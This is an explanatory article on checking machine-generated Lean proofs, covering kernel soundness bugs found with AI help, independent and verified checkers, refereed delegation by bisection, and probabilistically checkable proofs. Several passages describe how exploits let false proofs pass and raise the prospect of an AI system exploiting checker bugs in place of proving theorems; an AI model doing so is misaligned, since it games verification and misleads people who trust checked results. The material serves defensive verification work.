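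The disproof was invalid. In the account that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura attributes the disproof's acceptance to two unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of type definition, it built and checked a simplified version that left out some arguments, so it never checked those arguments. The old nanoda checked them but failed to verify a name inside another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in one of the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped.

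Both bugs were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's underlying logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel bug, because the elaborator checks the missing arguments itself. The proof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one survived export, so Comparator alone did not protect against it. An exported file goes to the checker without passing through the elaborator again, so the kernel has to catch every error itself.

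On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan located the bug by reducing the proof to a short proof of False, and reported it. Lean had given no error message, since the kernel had accepted every step. But if a checker accepts a disproof because of a bug, the parts of the proof about the Collatz procedure are probably irrelevant, so someone can delete material and run the checker again. If the checker still accepts a false result, what remains must trigger the bug, and if it now rejects the proof, the deleted part was needed.

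A proof of False can only mean that the checker or the logic is broken, whereas a disproof of an open conjecture might conceivably be right. This proof also gave the developers a small example in which to look for the check that the kernel had skipped. They proposed a fix within an hour of the report. Breitner, another Lean developer, reviewed and improved it, and they released a corrected version the same day.

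The reduced proof is now a permanent test for Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes a copy whose exported file has about 1,100 lines. An old release of the official kernel, version 4.28.0, accepts it in 39 milliseconds. The corrected kernel and current versions of nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

The proof's design explains much of the apparent coincidence of two bugs lining up. An accidental error is very unlikely to get past two checkers that fail rarely and independently, but an attacker can succeed with a different bug in each if a single proof can exploit both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that newly available models had become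 good enough to find such bugs.

A second checker can still help, since an up-to-date nanoda rejected the proof. But users have to update both programs, and the checkers have to be truly independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the official design.

### More kernel bugs found with AI

Kernel bugs were rare before 2026. That summer, researchers used AI models to look for them systematically. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists a dozen changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix known soundness problems, which are bugs that someone could exploit to prove a false statement. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, also affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

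Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains all three.

One concerned the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones, so it may confirm that a = b and that b = c, yet not that a = c. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them, so its result for a and c depended on which comparisons it had already made. Although a and c really are equal, a specially constructed definition could use the changing results to make its type conflict with the rule for computing with it, and this conflict made it possible to prove False. The kernel now stores each result separately.

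Another bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. In some cases the kernel returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression as badly formed, and then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug.

The last bug was in the software that manages the kernel's memory, outside the kernel's logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program still use each piece of memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push this count past its maximum, so that it restarted from a low number. Lean would then release memory that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove False.

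| Bug, with month of the fix | Who found it | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a kind of hidden definition (July) | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Does not apply, since the attack has to run inside Lean |
| Arguments that the kernel never checked (July) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Old version accepted the Collatz proof; current version rejects it |
| Remembered answers about equality (August) | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Rejects both known exploits |
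| Faulty test for propositions (August) | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing memory counter (August) | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Not affected |

Nanoda helped in most of these cases, but the faulty test for propositions shows that two separately written programs can contain the same mistake. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older versions could make Lean calculate incorrectly in rare cases. A checker with a different arithmetic library would catch these errors.

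All three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who writes an ordinary proof is very unlikely to run into them. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, such as an AI system that might exploit a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that by December 2026 he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He thinks the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. His view carries some weight because he works on Lean's kernels, but it is one developer's observation and would not include exploits that nobody noticed. The bug reports show that current models can find such exploits when asked.

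### More checkers and smaller kernels

One response was to encourage many more people to write checkers, and to test them all on the same examples. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website for this purpose. In late November 2026, its test suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 unusual cases that a checker may either accept or reject. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Rejecting a valid proof is less serious, because it wastes time but does not let a false theorem through.

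The arena had 36 checkers by then, including ones written in COBOL and TeX. The official kernel was correct on all 247 tests that have a definite right answer. Nanoda made no mistakes but declined two valid proofs. Lean4lean rejected all the invalid proofs but failed to accept seven valid ones, including a large proof about the equations of fluid flow. A checker written in Fortran wrongly accepted six invalid proofs, so a new checker isn't necessarily a reliable check on an existing one.

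A perfect score is only partly reassuring, because many of the invalid proofs come from known bugs, and a checker can pass every test and still have a new one. The tests are more useful for making sure that an old mistake does not return or appear in another checker.

Checking a proof several times now takes fairly little processor time. For the whole of Mathlib, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time in the arena's standard measure, and nanoda took 16 minutes. The fastest checker, nano-lean, took 63 seconds. On these figures, running all three takes only about 50% more processor time than running the official kernel alone.

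Another response is to make the kernel do less. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, raised this issue after the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The Collatz bug was in the Lean kernel's built-in rules for inductive types, which describe data such as lists and trees by listing the ways to construct them. Isabelle's main logic builds such types from simpler ingredients outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction normally leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. Paulson noted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

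The argument against this design is that the construction takes work, while built-in rules are convenient and let a checker compute quickly. Breitner has shown that in Lean, too, much of this work can happen outside the kernel. His tool `lean-inductive-models`, announced in August 2026, takes an inductive type and builds an equivalent one from a handful of basic types. It also produces Lean proofs that the new type obeys the expected rules. The tool caught both known exploits of the equality bug. A checker in the arena named ind-models, which appears to use this approach, took 36 minutes to check Mathlib, about 7% longer than the official kernel. So moving inductive types out of the kernel may slow checking much less than defenders of built-in rules would expect, at least for libraries like Mathlib.

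### A checker with its own correctness proof

Extra checkers make an undetected bug less likely. Testing cannot show that no bugs remain, but a proof about the checker could. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an early attempt at such a proof, for a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. This let him use Lean to verify the checker too, which would be much harder for a checker written in Rust or Scala. The project is ambitious because it includes the theory behind Lean's logic, and that part was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. In December Breitner reported rumours that AI had completed it, but nobody had published the result.

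Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July he began with a different idea, a checker that justifies its own work on each proof. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove, in a small separate system for set theory, that the two expressions stood for the same set. Such a checker could have bugs and still be safe to use, because a wrong step would have no justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner gave it up.

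He then turned to con-leche, a checker with a single correctness proof that covers every possible input. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. According to de Moura, it is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Once the correctness proof is done, it adds no work when con-leche runs. In the arena, con-leche checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time, about half the time the official kernel needed. In November 2026 people also used it on the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

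The correctness proof guarantees that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which interprets every type in the accepted file as a set and every value of that type as a member of the set. A proof is also a value, so the set for a proven statement must have a member. The set for False is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, provided that the program behaves as its code specifies.

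The guarantee does not mean that Con-leche accepts every correct proof. It gave no wrong answers in the arena, but it declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. When it declines a proof, the user learns nothing about whether the proof is valid and needs another checker.

The correctness proof also assumes that the set theory used to build the model is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* cites results by Werner and Carneiro on how strong such a theory has to be. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite numbers so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied this assumption for a long time without finding a contradiction. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that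 a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But this is a single fixed proof, and anyone can check it with other programs. The arena's tests include the whole con-leche development, and nanoda accepted it in about 85 seconds. An error would have to go undetected by every checker that accepts the proof, which is a much narrower risk than a bug that any future proof might trigger.

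The remaining risk lies in compiling and running the code. A fault in Lean's compiler or memory management could make con-leche behave differently from the code that Claude proved correct, and Selsam's memory bug shows that such faults occur in practice. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. With Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, he proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and supporting software, so a false proof would pass both only if it triggered a fault in each. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs both programs, along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

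## How can two disagreeing parties narrow an error down to one step?

Suppose a reader wants to check a machine-generated proof, but their computer is too small to run the checker, as Buzzard's was for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reader pays two companies to run it instead. One reports that the checker accepted the proof, and the other that the checker rejected it. The reader can't repeat the run to see who is right, and a vote would be a tie.

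In refereed delegation, two parties run the same deterministic computation (one that always gives the same result from the same input) and report different results. A referee with much less computing power questions them to narrow the disagreement to a single step, then executes that step to settle the dispute.

### From games to delegated computing

Theorists first studied this arrangement as a game. Two players with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers, and a referee with little power must pick the right one. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian examined how much such a referee can decide. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, they showed that with enough turns the referee can settle every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, far longer than the referee could work alone. If the players each speak only once,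 at the same time, the referee can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial (roughly, manageable) amount of memory.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes protocols in which a weak client hires several servers with limited computing power and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. In the main protocol, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs and ran on commercial cloud servers. The protocol assumes that no server can break a certain kind of hash function (explained below). Feige and Kilian could not assume this of players with unlimited power, so they used algebraic methods instead.

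### A dispute over eight steps

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a program that starts from 1 and repeats the same step eight times: multiply by 3, add 1, and keep the last two digits. Ana makes no mistakes, but Ben makes one at step 3 and then continues correctly from his wrong number.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 21 | 64 | 93 | 80 | 41 |
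| Ben | 1 | 4 | 13 | 41 | 24 | 73 | 20 | 61 | 84 |

The referee knows the program and the starting number but sees only the two final results, 41 and 84. The method for finding the disputed step is bisection, the repeated halving of the computation. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, describe how Quin does it, and here the procedure runs as follows:

1. The referee asks both parties for their number after step 4. They answer 21 and 24, so the referee looks in the first half.
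2. The referee asks for the number after step 2. Both answer 13, so the referee looks between steps 2 and 4.
3. The referee asks for the number after step 3. The answers are 40 and 41.
4. The parties agree after step 2 and disagree after step 3, so the referee executes step 3. Since 3 × 13 + 1 = 40, Ben is wrong.

The parties agree on the start and disagree on the end, so at least one step must begin with agreement and end with disagreement. The search always finds such a step because each question halves the interval while keeping an agreed number at its beginning and a disputed one at its end.

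The referee doesn't need to know in advance who is honest. If Ana is honest, all her numbers are correct, including the last one she and Ben agree on. Applying the next instruction to that number has only one correct result, so Ana's next number passes the referee's check and Ben's different number fails.

The step the search finds is a real error, but it isn't necessarily the first. Suppose Ben's numbers had been 1, 4, 14, 40, 21, 64, 94, 83 and 50. Step 2 is wrong, because it should give 13. Step 3 is also wrong, since 3 × 14 + 1 is 43, but it happens to bring Ben back to the correct number, 40. The referee finds agreement after step 4, disagreement after step 6 and agreement after step 5, so the search ends at step 6. That is enough to reject Ben's result, but repairing his program would still require finding the earlier mistakes. A program can also recover from an error without anyone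 cheating, for instance by overwriting a faulty value before using it.

VerSum, a system for outsourcing computations over large public records, removes this limitation by having the client compare the servers' entire histories up to a given step instead of their states at that step. If two servers agree on a history, they agree on everything in it, so the search ends at the first difference.

### Committing to a large state

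Real programs can have gigabytes of memory, too much for a weak referee to download at every question, so the parties send hashes of the program's state instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). If the function is collision-resistant, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Equal hashes then mean equal states, and a hash that a party has sent is called a commitment because the party can't later present a different state for it.

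The parties hash the memory using a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, so that the referee can do the final check without all the data. With a single hash of the whole memory, the referee would need all the data to recompute it. To build the tree, the parties divide the memory into small blocks, hash each block, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root. To show that a block belongs to a root, a party sends the block and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. With 2³⁰ blocks and 32-byte hashes, that means 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

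A single instruction usually touches only a few blocks. The referee can therefore execute the disputed step without seeing the rest of the memory:

1. A party sends the blocks that the instruction uses, with their neighbouring hashes. The referee checks them against the root on which both parties agree.
2. The referee executes the instruction on those blocks.
3. The referee computes the new root from the changed blocks and the same neighbouring hashes.
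4. A party that committed to a different root loses.

So even if the checker needs 500 gigabytes of memory, the referee can manage with a few kilobytes.

### Twenty rounds or four

For a computation of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, repeatedly halving the disputed range isolates a single step in 20 rounds. Each party sends one intermediate commitment per round, and the referee executes only the isolated step. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

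The referee can also ask for several commitments in each round. Thirty-one evenly spaced commitments split the disputed interval into 32 parts. Since 32⁴ = 2²⁰, four rounds are enough to narrow 2²⁰ steps down to one. In general, splitting the interval into k parts each round narrows n steps down to one in log n / log k rounds, rounded up, with k − 1 commitments per round.

| Parts per round | Rounds | Commitments per round | Total from each party | Data at 32 bytes each |
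|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 32 | 4 | 31 | 124 | 4 kilobytes |
| 1,024 | 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 65 kilobytes |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 34 megabytes |

If each round requires a day's wait, four rounds are better than twenty. But halving is preferable when each commitment is expensive, as it is on some of the systems described below.

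The parties do much more work than the referee. Each must run the whole computation and then recover intermediate states as the referee asks for them. A party that saved none of these states has to rerun half of the computation for the first question, a quarter for the next, and so on. These reruns total less than one full run, and saving some states during the first run reduces them further.

### What can go wrong

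Two honest parties must get identical states, down to the last bit. Random numbers, clock readings, the order in which parallel tasks finish and the amount of memory in a machine can all prevent this. For example, Lean's overflowing memory counter was a danger only on machines with plenty of free memory, so a file built to exploit it might have given two honest parties different results. A common remedy is to define the computation as a run of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with exact rules for every instruction.

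The parties also need the complete program and its input. If the author of a proof publishes only its hash, nobody else can run the checker, so nobody can show that a claim about the result is false.

At least one honest party has to be able to run the whole computation and keep answering until the last round. If both parties are wrong in different ways, the referee will catch one of them but may then accept the other's false result. If they make the same mistake, they agree, and the referee never checks the result. More parties help because only one has to be honest. The referee can settle disputes between two parties at a time and drop each loser. An honest party never loses, so one honest party out of a hundred is enough, whereas a majority vote would need 51.

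### Disputes about formal proofs

Most disputes about a formal proof don't need bisection, because the proof's steps are already in a file that both parties have, whereas Ana's and Ben's intermediate numbers exist only once somebody runs the program. If the checker rejects theorem 812,344, whoever ran it can name that theorem in one message. The referee then checks the theorem, using the definitions and earlier statements it depends on but not the proofs of those statements. If the theorem fails, the proof is bad; otherwise the objection was wrong.

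Bisection becomes useful when even a single check takes more computation than the referee can do. A one-word `rfl` proof, for example, can make the kernel carry out a billion operations. If two parties report different outcomes, about 30 halvings reduce their dispute to one operation.

Bisection can also settle disputes in which no line of the proof is wrong. Suppose the two companies translate the same Lean source text into an exported proof file and get different files. Even if both files pass the kernel, bisecting the elaborator's run would show which company ran it correctly.

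Winning such a dispute shows only that a party ran the checker correctly, and the checker may still have a bug. In July 2026, for example, two honest parties would both have reported that Lean's kernel accepted the Collatz disproof. A referee also can't bisect a disagreement between Lean's kernel and nanoda, because the two programs pass through different states. Informal proofs have no exact rule that produces the next state, so researchers have proposed a related protocol, called debate, for arguments that no machine can execute.

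### Paying someone to check

Much of the practical experience with these protocols comes from blockchains. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger maintained by many computers, which all repeat the same computations so that they agree on the results. This makes it hard to corrupt but very slow. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, compare Ethereum's capacity for processing transactions to that of a typical smartphone. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, is therefore a natural referee that can be trusted but can do little computation.

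Teutsch and Reitwießner designed a system called Truebit, in which somebody runs a large task outside Ethereum and submits only the result. Anyone else can run the task too and object. If someone does, a smart contract settles the dispute through a verification game, in which one honest objector is enough to defeat a wrong result.

If every submitted result is correct, objectors earn nothing for checking, so they stop, and a false result can then get through. To keep them checking, Truebit occasionally injects wrong results and rewards whoever detects them. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead proposes that several chosen solvers must all submit a result. Each also submits the root of a hash tree of its intermediate states, mixed with a private secret, and reveals one random entry. A solver who hasn't done the work can't simply copy someone else's tree, because the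 secrets differ.

### Arbitrum and BoLD

Arbitrum executes transactions outside Ethereum and posts a claim about the result roughly once an hour. Ethereum doesn't check the claim, but it gives anyone about seven days to dispute it. Users can't withdraw their money to Ethereum until the claim is confirmed.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol that Arbitrum introduced in 2020. The defender of a claim posts a commitment to the midpoint of the disputed computation, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one instruction is left, and the defender must then prove to Ethereum that the instruction's result is correct. The deployed version saved time by splitting the interval into more than two parts. The parties also swapped roles after each move, so every move narrowed the dispute.

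Each party had a clock that ran only during its own turn, as in chess, and a party whose clock ran out lost. The moves themselves took several hours, but each clock allowed about a week in case an attacker kept the honest party's messages off Ethereum. The long delay was therefore mostly a safety margin and had little to do with the number of halvings.

Attackers could stall this protocol by pretending to disagree with one another, because each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. If one attacker backed a false claim and nine accomplices backed the true one, the accomplices could challenge the first attacker one after another, losing each dispute as slowly as possible. With ten attackers, Alvarez and colleagues' formula gives a delay of about 20 clock periods, or roughly 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of known parties take part.

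BoLD, the replacement, has been running on Ethereum since 12 February 2025. As in VerSum, parties commit to the whole history of the computation. Once somebody has committed to the correct history, there is only one correct answer at each halving, and any honest party can supply it. Disputes are therefore tied to claims rather than to the parties who made them, so an attacker's accomplice can't defeat the true claim by pretending to defend it and losing on purpose. If one honest party goes offline, another can carry on. BoLD settles all disputes within two clock periods, however many attackers there are.

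Committing to every state of a very long computation would take too many hashes. In an example from Alvarez and colleagues with 2⁵⁵ instructions, the parties first commit to every 2²⁵th state, which takes 2³⁰ hashes, and find the stretch where they disagree. Then they commit to the 2²⁵ states within it. The deployed system has three such levels. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the parties first find the block of transactions on which they disagree and then continue the search inside it.

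*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party needs to post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute. Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks a week, which leaves plenty of room for them. Each transaction uses about 500,000 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. At the gas price and exchange rate Shoup assumes in *Fraud Proof Protocols* (0.0000001 ETH per unit and $2,000 per ETH), all 60 would cost about 3 ETH, or $6,000.

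The deposits are much larger. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ETH for posting a claim, plus 555 and 79 ETH for disputes at the two finer levels. Honest parties get their deposits back and can pool money to cover them. The amounts are high because a false claim can extend everyone's wait for withdrawals from one week to two. In October 2024 Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion for its users, and it estimated that delaying all of it by a week would cost them about $3.3 million in lost returns. With the recommended deposits and very high gas prices, it calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend.

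Shoup derives a more general relation for a simplified, single-level BoLD. Suppose an attacker has a budget T, each claim requires a deposit B, and defending against one false claim costs P. The attacker can make T/B false claims, so the defenders need at most

C = (T/B) × P + B.

A larger deposit reduces the number of attacks but costs the defenders more to post. The defenders' total, C, is smallest when the deposit B is √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). With T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the best deposit is about 2,000 ETH, and the defenders need about 4,000 ETH to withstand an attacker with 750 times as much.

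A competing protocol, Dave, arranges claims in a tournament. The defenders' costs then grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, so they need much less money, but disputes can take longer. Shoup calculates that eight false claims can make a Dave dispute last 12 days even if the attacker never blocks a message, whereas a BoLD dispute would last about seven. Shoup is one of BoLD's designers, but *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* also says that a Dave dispute takes two to five clock periods, against a maximum of two for BoLD.

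Bisection may not remain the cheapest option. Shoup estimates that a cryptographic proof of an entire hourly claim, which needs only one prover and no bisection, would cost at most 0.8 ETH, compared with 1.3 ETH for defending against a single challenge in his version of BoLD. Producing such a proof every hour would cost about $14 million a year, so he suggests doing it only when somebody objects.

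### Verde and the problem of rounding

Training a neural network is also a long computation that people often delegate. *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI* (2019) described Truebit as probably inadequate for machine learning because its verification game was too inefficient for data-heavy tasks. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues adapt refereed delegation to machine learning.

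In Verde, two or more companies, called trainers, train the same model from the same starting values on the same data. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute in two phases. The first phase finds a single training step, which is one update of the model's parameters. Trainers save checkpoints, which are copies of their parameters and related data, and send the referee hashes of them. The referee picks the first checkpoint that differs, and the trainers rerun the steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until one step remains. Arun and colleagues don't use halving here because each round has fewer than 100 hashes, and sending them all at once is quicker.

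With 20 checkpoints per level, a trainer reruns 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or just over 5%. For Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, storing the parameters alone takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per level, the trainer reruns only about 1% of the training, but the storage rises to a few terabytes.

One training step can still be too much for the referee to compute, so the second phase narrows the dispute to a single operation within it. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, each with arrays of numbers as inputs and outputs. The trainers send a hash for every operation, and the referee finds the first one that differs. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee uses a hash tree to check which array an earlier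 operation produced. The referee has to calculate something only if the trainers agree on both the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Honest trainers on different hardware may also get different results because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218. The graphics processors (GPUs) used to train neural networks add many numbers in parallel, and different GPU models may add them in different orders. Even a difference in the last digit produces a completely different hash, so the referee could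 rule against an honest trainer.

Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order wherever it affects the result. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, so RepOps calculates entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. The fixed order makes the chips less efficient. The table shows how much longer tasks took with RepOps than with standard software.

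| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

On the 40 GB A100, two trainers of Llama-1B would together use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run, before any dispute. A cryptographic proof would need far more. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

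In an alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, trainers calculate with higher precision and record certain rounding decisions so that others can repeat them. This slows training by only 20% to 40% for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step. It also works only if all hardware differences stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

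The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested supports only 32-bit numbers, although developers often train with 16-bit ones to save time and memory. It also gives identical results only when each trainer uses a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many at once. Extending it to multiple GPUs would also require fixing the order in which the GPUs combine their results, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

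## Can a few random checks expose an error anywhere in a long proof?

Random checks of an ordinary proof usually miss an error confined to one step. The prover can make such an error easier to detect by rewriting the proof in a redundant form, where one wrong step makes a large share of the text inconsistent. The verifier then reads only a tiny part of the text and, unlike in bisection, needs no second party to dispute the result.

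### How encoding spreads an error

Suppose a program starts from 5 and adds 3 twice. A correct run records 5, 8, 11, and a faulty run records 5, 8, 12. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 97, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

To encode a record, the prover finds the polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes the three recorded values at x = 0, 1 and 2, and writes down its values at all 97 positions from 0 to 96. For the correct record the polynomial is 3x + 5. For the faulty one it is 3x + 5 + x(x − 1)/2. The two tables begin like this:

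| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Faulty | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 30 | 38 |

Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree in at most two places, so changing one number in the record has changed 95 of the 97 entries. The verifier has no correct copy to compare with, but it can pick a random position and check that the next entry is 3 larger. This check always passes in the correct table, but in the faulty one the difference at position x is 3 + x, so the check fails at 96 of the 97 positions, all except 0.

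A dishonest prover might instead write the correct table and put 12 at position 2 only. Just two of the 97 checks would then fail. The verifier's defence is to work out that entry from others instead of reading it. Every polynomial f of degree at most 2 satisfies

f(2) = 3f(2 + r) − 3f(2 + 2r) + f(2 + 3r)

for any r. With r = 10, the verifier reads 41, 71 and 4 at positions 12, 22 and 32, and gets 11. To make 12 look right, the prover would have to corrupt a large part of the table, and random checks would expose that.

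In this example, the encoding of a correct record happens to obey the program's rule even outside the original positions. That isn't usually true, so real proofs need additional techniques.

### Transparent proofs

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, applied this idea to proofs too long for one person to check. One of their examples was the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof, the work of many mathematicians, ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. They showed how to turn any formal proof into what they called a transparent proof, which a verifier can check in time that depends on the logarithm of its length. Logarithms grow very slowly. Babai and colleagues point out that even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is below 300.

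Their construction goes roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs a program that checks the formal proof, and writes down the full history of the run. Any error in this history makes two of its records contradict each other, for instance when one record reads a value from memory that an earlier one did not write.
2. Sorting the records brings the contradicting ones together. The prover records the sorting too, so that every rule of the whole procedure concerns only neighbouring entries.
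3. The prover encodes everything with polynomials, and the verifier checks random places.

The prover must encode the theorem as well as the proof. Otherwise a correct proof of a slightly altered theorem could pass, since a verifier who reads only a few places would probably miss the alteration. Encoding the theorem protects it against tampering but not against misformalisation, because a badly chosen definition remains in the encoded version.

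For a proof of length P and any ε > 0, the transparent version takes about P^(1+ε) operations to produce and (log P)^O(1/ε) to check. A smaller ε makes the transparent version shorter but the check longer. With P = 2²⁰ and ε = 1/2, the length can rise to 2³⁰, about a thousand times the original. With ε = 1/10, it rises only fourfold. But even if the unknown constant inside O(1/ε) were 1, the check would take 20² = 400 operations in the first case and 20¹⁰, about ten trillion, in the second, far more than reading the original would take. So the 1991 result mainly describes what happens as proofs become extremely long.

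Babai and colleagues hoped that a single reliable PC could monitor many unreliable supercomputers. Only the small checking program would have to be correct, and the same program would work for every problem.

### The PCP theorem

In 1992 researchers reduced the amount a checker must read to a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. This requires writing the proof in a special format, called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, which makes it longer. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) describes the increase in length as modest.

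The theorem concerns the class NP, which contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is such a problem. In the notation of Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, the theorem is

NP ⊆ PCP[log n, 1].

The brackets give the verifier's resources, up to constant factors: log n random bits and 1 bit of reading. So the verifier V tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, which is enough to pick a place in the proof, and then reads a constant number of bits. For every statement x and proof π,

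- if x is true, some π makes V accept with probability 1;
- if x is false, every π makes V accept with probability at most 1/2.

Repeating the check 20 times independently lowers the chance of accepting a false statement from 1/2 to at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty repetitions are enough whether the proof has a thousand steps or a trillion.

### Doubling the violated fraction

Dinur's new proof of the theorem shows more directly where the visible errors come from. It begins with a network of points, and the prover must give each point a value. Each link between two points imposes a rule on their values. For example, the values might be three colours, with a rule that linked points have different colours. Standard translations turn the question of whether a formal proof exists into a network like this.

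Suppose the network has 2²⁰ links, one for each step of a proof, and the theorem is false. Whatever values the prover chooses, at least one rule must fail, but perhaps only one. The violated fraction is then 1/2²⁰, and a random check is as hopeless as before. One round of gap amplification at least doubles this fraction, in three operations:

1. Add links that impose no rule, so that every point has the same number of links and the whole network is well connected. This lowers the violated fraction, but only by a constant factor.
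2. Replace the links with walks of t steps. Each point must now record values for all the points within about t/2 steps, and the rule for a walk is that the records at its two ends agree and obey the old rules between them. A random walk has about t chances to cross the bad link. Dinur guarantees an increase by a factor of roughly √t, even if a dishonest prover writes conflicting records.
3. The records are now long, so replace each rule with several small rules about short symbols. This again costs a constant factor.

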